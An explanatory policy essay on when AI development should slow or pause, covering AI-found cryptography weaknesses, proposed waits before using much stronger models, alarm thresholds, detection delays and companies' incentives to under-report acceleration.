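In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) says the agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

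In their reply of 5 December, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards. They did not announce a pause. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* describes rules intended to stop users from developing new or improved ways to break widely used cryptography.

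The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. Goldwasser's main reason was that nobody can assume discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

A short lead over other groups is a strong argument against a long pause in the search. If other groups are six months behind, a pause gains at most about six months before one of them could find the same weakness, and replacing a widely used method takes much longer. Defenders also can't replace a method if they don't know it is broken. Keeping a finding secret for a while has fewer drawbacks, because the people responsible for the method can start work while attackers remain unaware.

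A short pause could still be worthwhile if a company's models were finding weaknesses faster than it could report them safely, or if it couldn't protect the findings from theft. This trigger would again be a ratio, in this case of findings to the capacity to handle them.

### Proposals to pace AI development

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

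Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation for the leading companies. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

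A fixed wait has the useful property of slowing fast progress more than slow progress. Suppose each model is needed to build the next:

| Time to build the next model | Time including the wait | Slow-down |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 to 9 months | 1.3 to 1.5 times |
| 4 weeks | 13 to 17 weeks | 3 to 4 times |

No matter how fast the models became, a company could take at most four to six such steps a year. The wait might slow research less than this limit suggests, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime. The effect also depends heavily on what counts as "much stronger". A company could stay below that threshold by releasing a series of small improvements, so the rule should compare each model with the last one that went through a full wait.

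Whether 60 to 90 days is long enough depends on what evaluators can do in that time. METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic took eleven weeks, which is within that range, but METR had about two and a half full-time staff there and still reported high uncertainty. Bot Mutiny notes that METR's estimate was about 2, but that METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. A list of traits is easier to apply than a rate of discovery, but it can cover too much, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that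 builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. That ban would also need a measurable threshold, because AI already does part of the work of building its successors.

Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term means that established companies shape regulation to serve their own interests, for example by making it too expensive for smaller rivals to compete. The charge fits the plan's compulsory assessments better than its wait before using a much stronger model. Assessments can cost a small company as much as a large one, so exempting small developers would matter. The wait burdens the leading companies most because they are the ones with such models.

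Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but they think the pace will depend mostly on human and organizational change rather than on AI's capability. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They think institutions need reform and that society's resilience is the most neglected defence.

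If discoveries have little effect until organizations adopt them, a trigger based on laboratory speed would often go off long before anything changed outside the laboratory. Hospitals, for example, have to test a new drug, buy it and train staff before it affects patients. The argument is weaker for discoveries that work without anyone's cooperation, such as a way for an attacker to break a signature scheme. Speed triggers are therefore most useful for AI research itself and for discoveries that one person could misuse, while measures of adoption are better for most other discoveries.

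### False alarms and late alarms

Any trigger can go off too early or too late, and lowering the risk of one raises the risk of the other. Read as a probability, METR's estimate for Anthropic (1.9 times the earlier pace, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8) means roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. Whether a threshold of 2 has been crossed then depends on the rule:

| Rule | Central estimate needed, given the same uncertainty |
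|---|---|
| Act unless a doubling can be ruled out | About 1.4 |
| Act if a doubling is more likely than not | 2 |
| Act only if the pace has clearly more than doubled | About 2.5 |

With an estimate of 1.9, only the first rule requires action. The choice of rule matters as much as the threshold, so a company that publishes a multiple should also publish how sure it has to be.

How certain we should be before acting depends on how much harm a late alarm would do compared with a false one. At a 40% chance that concern is warranted, acting is worthwhile if a late alarm would do more than 1.5 times as much harm. If it would do nine times as much, a 10% chance is enough. People disagree greatly about these harms, because some think a late alarm could be catastrophic and others think a false one would mainly help foreign competitors.

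A company need not settle that argument at the start if it matches its response to the strength of the evidence. Improving logging and calling an outside evaluator take little effort, so it can do both at 1.4. Stopping development is far more disruptive and needs stronger evidence. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

### The cost of delay

Waiting for better evidence takes time, and AI keeps improving in the meantime:

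*progress before a response = multiple of the old pace × (time to detect the change + time to respond)*

If it takes six months to detect a speedup and two more to respond, AI makes 16 months of normal progress in that time at double the old pace, 40 months at five times and 80 months at ten times. OpenAI's Critical level requires progress at five times the 2024 pace to last for several months. If that means three months, OpenAI will have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it meets the condition.

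Reporting schedules add to the delay. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. If acceleration starts just after that date, the next regular report may come about seven months later. Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but this doesn't shorten the delay if Anthropic hasn't noticed the acceleration. Anthropic admitted in its own filing that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards.

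The wait for outside review can also be long. METR's review of the models of 15 July came out on 5 November, 16 weeks later. At double the normal pace, those 16 weeks would contain 32 weeks of normal progress.

Evaluators can shorten the delay by watching measures that change early, such as how often agents complete research tasks without help. These measures are noisier than capability indexes and will cause more false alarms. A company that relies on forecasts should give them to an auditor beforehand, so that someone can later check whether it tends to underestimate acceleration.

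### Secret results and under-reporting

Discoveries can't set off a trigger if nobody outside the company knows about them. Companies have real reasons for secrecy, since a training method is worth money and publishing a way to break a cipher is dangerous. Anthropic removed forecasts and most of METR's best evidence, saying they could speed up other developers.

One partial solution is for a company to publish a hash of each important result when it finds it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and finding a different file with the same code is practically impossible. The code gives nothing away, but once the company releases the file, anyone can confirm that it existed on the earlier date. This would make it possible to reconstruct the true rate of discovery later, though a company could still leave out results it never intended to reveal. (It also depends on the hash function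 surviving AI's advances in cryptography.)

Companies have an incentive to under-report because crossing a threshold brings extra work and scrutiny, though at other times they may exaggerate their progress to attract investors. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a report if it covers a model past the research threshold and has significant redactions, but Anthropic decides whether either condition applies. Zinner found the November decision in the filing but not in Anthropic's newsroom. Companies selling shares can be sued for hiding serious risks from buyers, so securities law may have been a stronger reason to disclose than the safety policy.

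Employees are another safeguard. Anthropic promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 of them and to let staff report violations anonymously. Until July, it promised unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, so fewer people can now notice if the public version is misleading.

A regulator could discourage companies from withholding data by treating a threshold as crossed unless the company gives an outside evaluator enough evidence to rule it out. Withholding data would then trigger the extra safeguards sooner rather than delay them. The standard would have to allow for uncertainty, since Anthropic said in February that, even with full access to its own data, it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that its earlier research threshold had been crossed.
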